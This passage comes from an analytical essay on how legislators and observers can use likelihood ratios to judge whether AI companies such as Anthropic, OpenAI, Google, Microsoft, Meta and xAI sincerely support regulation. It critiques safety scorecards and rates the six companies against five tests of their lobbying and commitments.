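The result also depends on the observer's starting estimate. With the original ratios, an observer who starts at 10 percent ends at 24 percent, and one who starts at 50 percent ends at 74 percent.

If several ratios change at once, the range widens further. Starting from the same 25 percent, a defender of the company might choose ratios of 1.5, 2, 8 and 0.7 and reach 85 percent, while a critic might choose 1, 1, 2 and 0.2 and reach 12 percent. An observer should therefore do the calculation at least twice, with the most generous and the harshest ratios that seem reasonable, and report the range.

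The method still helps people see what they disagree about. If two legislative aides differ only on the ratio they assign to the delay, they can stop arguing about the company's character and find out whether the rule would hurt the company more than its competitors.

An observer should also consider what a company didn't do. In the invented figures, 60 percent of sincere companies and 90 percent of self-serving ones would decline to back the delay, so declining has a ratio of 0.67 and is much weaker evidence than backing it.

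An action's apparent absence is even weaker evidence when the action is secret. Suppose only one in ten weak drafts leaks. Then 98 percent of sincere companies and 95 percent of self-serving ones would have no leaked draft, a ratio of only 1.03. So although Anthropic's leaked draft is evidence about Anthropic, the lack of one from Google or OpenAI is hardly evidence in their favor. Many people in Washington might be circulating such drafts. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the number of lobbyists working on AI policy rose from 1,672 at the end of 2022 to more than 6,000 in 2025.

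### Counting one decision twice

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something new. In November, Anthropic announced that it had postponed a model, moved staff to safety work and paused general releases. These may all have followed from one decision to put safeguards ahead of speed. If the imaginary developer took similar steps because of a single decision, counting the ratio of 4 twice would wrongly raise the estimate from 49 percent to 79 percent.

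The observer should instead ask how likely the second action was, given that the company had already taken the first. If 90 percent of sincere companies that postponed a model would also move staff, and 80 percent of self-serving ones would, moving staff has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1. The probability that the company is sincere then rises to 52 percent.

Critics can make the same mistake. Anthropic's draft bill had several weak terms, including the court petition, the unlicensed evaluators and the broad preemption. A critic who gave each of these a ratio of 0.4 would reduce the imaginary developer's chance to about 13 percent because of one document. It makes more sense to choose a single ratio for the whole draft, and to set it lower the weaker the draft is.

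### Treating opposition to a bad bill as insincerity

A sincere company should oppose a rule that would do the public more harm than good. Anthropic's opposition to the Illinois liability shield, for instance, is not evidence that its support for regulation is insincere.

California's SB 1047 is a harder case. According to a 2025 summary by the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI argued that the bill could harm national security by driving advanced research abroad, and Google warned that it could fragment regulation. Each company may have believed its own argument, but a self-serving company would have argued the same thing.

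Suppose 30 percent of sincere companies and 60 percent of self-serving ones would oppose a well-written safety bill. A sincere company is then half as likely to oppose it as a self-serving one, a ratio of 0.5. If the bill is badly written, the figures might be 60 and 70 percent, which raises the ratio to about 0.86. Opposition to a bad bill is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity, so an observer has to assess the bill before drawing conclusions about the companies that oppose it.

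The alternative a company proposes is often better evidence of its sincerity than its opposition to a bill. A company that objects to one clause and offers another that protects the public equally well is behaving as a sincere supporter of regulation would. If legislators fix the clause and the company finds a new objection, the original objection was probably not its real reason for opposing the bill.

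### Punishing companies that disclose more

Suppose two developers each have ten serious safety failures in a year. One publishes eight of them and the other publishes one. An observer who counted published failures would conclude that the more open developer was eight times as bad, although both had the same number.

Much of the evidence against Anthropic's safety practices comes from material the company chose to share, such as the examples it gave METR. Those examples are evidence about how good the monitoring is, and the decision to share them is evidence of openness. Neither shows that Anthropic was pretending to want regulation.

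The leaked draft is different, because Anthropic didn't choose to publish it. It deserves no credit for openness there.

Companies will disclose less if journalists and legislators punish disclosure. But they shouldn't excuse a bad practice just because the company admitted to it, or a company could avoid criticism by confessing first.

### Reading a company as one mind

People within a company disagree, and the person quoted in the newspaper may not control what the company's lobbyists ask for. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has said that the world should take the risks of AI as seriously as climate change. In 2025 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that the biggest risk could be missing out. Both may have been sincere, but a legislator who wants to know what Google will support should give more weight to Pichai's statement, because he runs the whole company.

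OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund the super PAC network Leading the Future, but Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, says the company doesn't directly fund any super PACs. The network opposed Alex Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act, but it supports the softened version that became law, according to CNBC.

Anthropic's chief executive says he never read the draft bill that his staff gave to Congress. The company has also lobbied on many other issues, which in the second quarter included export controls, cybersecurity, AI safety standards, defense procurement and health care, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Since November, Anthropic has had public shareholders, who may care less about its mission than its founders do.

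The remedy is to give the most weight to the actions of people who can commit the company. A president's personal donation is weaker evidence about the company than a draft its lobbyists deliver, but it still counts because he helps run the company. An observer can also ask which side won the last time the company's safety staff and its lobbyists disagreed.

### The AI Safety Index

Several organizations grade AI developers, but their grades may not be a good measure of sincerity. The best-known grades come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition came out in July. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. Staff collected public evidence and sent the companies a survey. A panel of seven experts then graded the companies against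 fixed standards rather than against each other.

| Company | Overall score (of 4.3) | Existential safety | Information sharing, including lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | D+ | B− |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | D | B− |
| Meta | 1.32 | F | D+ |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| Microsoft | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded |

These scores mostly measure how carefully a company handles its own models. Lobbying is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain, and each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score. If reviewers weighted the indicators equally, lobbying would count for a sixtieth of the total, and improving from the worst possible lobbying record to an A would add only 0.07 points. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is 0.38 points.

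The evidence behind the lobbying indicator is more useful than the grades. For each law, staff listed the public statements, testimony, consultation responses and trade association memberships they found. They recorded, for example, that Sam Altman asked the Senate for federal licensing in 2023 and told Congress in 2025 that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. They also recorded that Elon Musk publicly supported SB 1047 in 2024, although xAI was silent on most AI laws.

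Google and Meta belong to a trade association, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, that opposed the Illinois audit law, SB 315. Their membership is weaker evidence of their own views than it looks, because an association's official position can differ from what its members want, as Swenson found with employers in the 1960s. But a member that disagrees can say so publicly, and there is no record of Google or Meta doing so.

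The index has several weaknesses:

- It contradicts itself. Reviewers criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 53, but the evidence they received listed OpenAI as having no public stance on the bill. OpenAI's overall grade is C in the results table and C+ in the text.
- For xAI, the 2025 summary said of several laws that staff had found no public information. The 2026 edition says "no public stance", which turns a failed search into a finding about the company.
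- The evidence stops at June 3, 2026, before Anthropic's leaked draft, OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's essays on slowing down.
- Companies control most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor practices from poor transparency, and that it can't verify individual company claims.
- The institute campaigns for strict AI laws, and one of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, a group that OpenAI subpoenaed. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so outsiders can't check whether this affected the results.

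It also leaves out Microsoft, although Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) names Microsoft, Meta and Google as the top spenders on AI lobbying in 2025.

The index reports that Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI and Hassabis have joined Anthropic in endorsing a joint pause instead, but only if other companies and countries also join on terms that everyone can verify, and none of them has offered to pause first.

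### AI Lab Watch

The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman scored seven companies on their preparations for extreme risks on his website, AI Lab Watch. The categories include testing for dangerous abilities, preventing misuse, protecting model weights, publishing safety research, and guarding against models that scheme against their developers. The best company got 70 percent for safety research, but none got more than 14 percent for preventing misuse or 5 percent for protecting weights.

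Stein-Perlman calls the scores and weights "largely judgment calls" and endorses the words on the site more than the numbers. His announcement post, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, describes the scorecard mostly as a collection of information. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

The site also has a separate record of what companies have said and done about AI laws, which is more useful than the scorecard for judging their support for regulation. Unlike the index, it covers Microsoft, which it lists with OpenAI, Google and Meta among the companies that lobbied against parts of the EU's AI Act. It also includes companies' formally registered positions on SB 1047. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and Anthropic at first made its support conditional on amendments.

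The two projects sometimes interpret the same evidence differently. Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the benefits of the final SB 1047 probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic was not certain. The index calls this cautious support, while AI Lab Watch counts Anthropic as neutral. The choice of label would change the likelihood ratio, so an observer should read the letter instead of relying on either one. AI Lab Watch also lists OpenAI as an opponent of SB 53, though OpenAI says it only commented on how to make the bill consistent with other rules.

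### The six developers against the five tests

The table below rates the six developers on the five tests. A company passes if it did something a self-serving company would probably have avoided. On the money and lobbying test, it passes if its spending matches its public statements. It fails if it did the opposite. "Mixed" means substantial evidence on both sides, or a real sacrifice that was too small or ambiguous to settle the matter. "Unknown" means the public record is too thin to judge. In the last column, any broken promise counts against a company, but a kept promise counts in its favor only if keeping it required a large sacrifice.

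| Company | Enforcement | Liability | Delay | Money and lobbying | Kept commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mixed: shared damaging evidence with METR, but its draft bill made models hard to block | Mixed: opposed the Illinois shield, but accepts only liability based on fault | Mixed: postponed a model, but will wait longer only if rivals do | Mixed: its gifts match its public position, but its draft bill didn't | Mixed: kept its limits against the Pentagon, but dropped its promise to pause |
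| OpenAI | Mixed: endorsed outside audits, but chose the milder Massachusetts bill | Failed: backed the Illinois shield | Mixed: paused twice, but had an incident to fix | Mixed: its president funds opponents of strict state laws, but with his own money | Failed: reportedly never delivered computing power it promised for safety research |
| Google | Unknown: backed preemption in 2025, but its position on current federal terms is unclear | Unknown: no position on the Illinois shield | Unknown: backed a joint slowdown that has cost it nothing | Mixed: Hassabis warns of danger while its trade groups oppose state laws | Failed: dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons |
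| Microsoft | Unknown: no position on current federal terms | Unknown: no position on the Illinois shield | Unknown: backed a joint slowdown that has cost it nothing | Unknown: no known gifts to either AI network | Unknown: met most White House promises, but no expensive test is on record |
| Meta | Unknown: no position on current federal terms | Unknown: no position on the Illinois shield | Unknown: no clear position on a slowdown | Passed: openly funds candidates who want lighter rules, as it says it does | Unknown: weakened its pause pledge, but the cost of keeping it is unclear |
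| xAI | Unknown: Musk backed SB 1047, but the company is silent | Unknown: no position on the Illinois shield | Unknown: Musk backed a joint slowdown that has cost it nothing | Unknown: Musk's donations have too many possible motives | Failed: finished its promised safety framework months late |

Meta is the only company that passes, and it passes on consistency. This gives a legislator reason to believe Meta when it says it wants lighter rules.

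Some of the other marks are close calls. OpenAI would fail on money and lobbying if its president is taken to speak for the company. Anthropic would fail on kept commitments if only promises about building AI counted, and not its limits on military use.

Google's mark on enforcement could also be harsher, but failing it for opposing one bill would repeat the mistake described above. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagreed with Google and OpenAI over a Massachusetts Senate proposal to require independent evaluations every four months. Google could object to that schedule and still accept outside evaluation.

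Adding up the marks would be misleading. A "mixed" mark can come from weak evidence that roughly cancels out or from strong evidence on both sides, and which of the five tests matter most depends on the decision. A legislator deciding whether to trust a company's advice on a liability clause should look mainly at the liability column.

More than half of the marks are "unknown", and none of those are for Anthropic or OpenAI, the companies that journalists and advocates have examined most closely. The table therefore can't show whether Microsoft is more or less sincere than either company.

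A legislator could fill many of the gaps by sending all six companies the same written questions and publishing the answers. A refusal to answer would also be evidence. If 80 percent of sincere companies would answer but only 50 percent of self-serving ones would, a refusal has a ratio of 0.4, the same as the private draft in the worked example.
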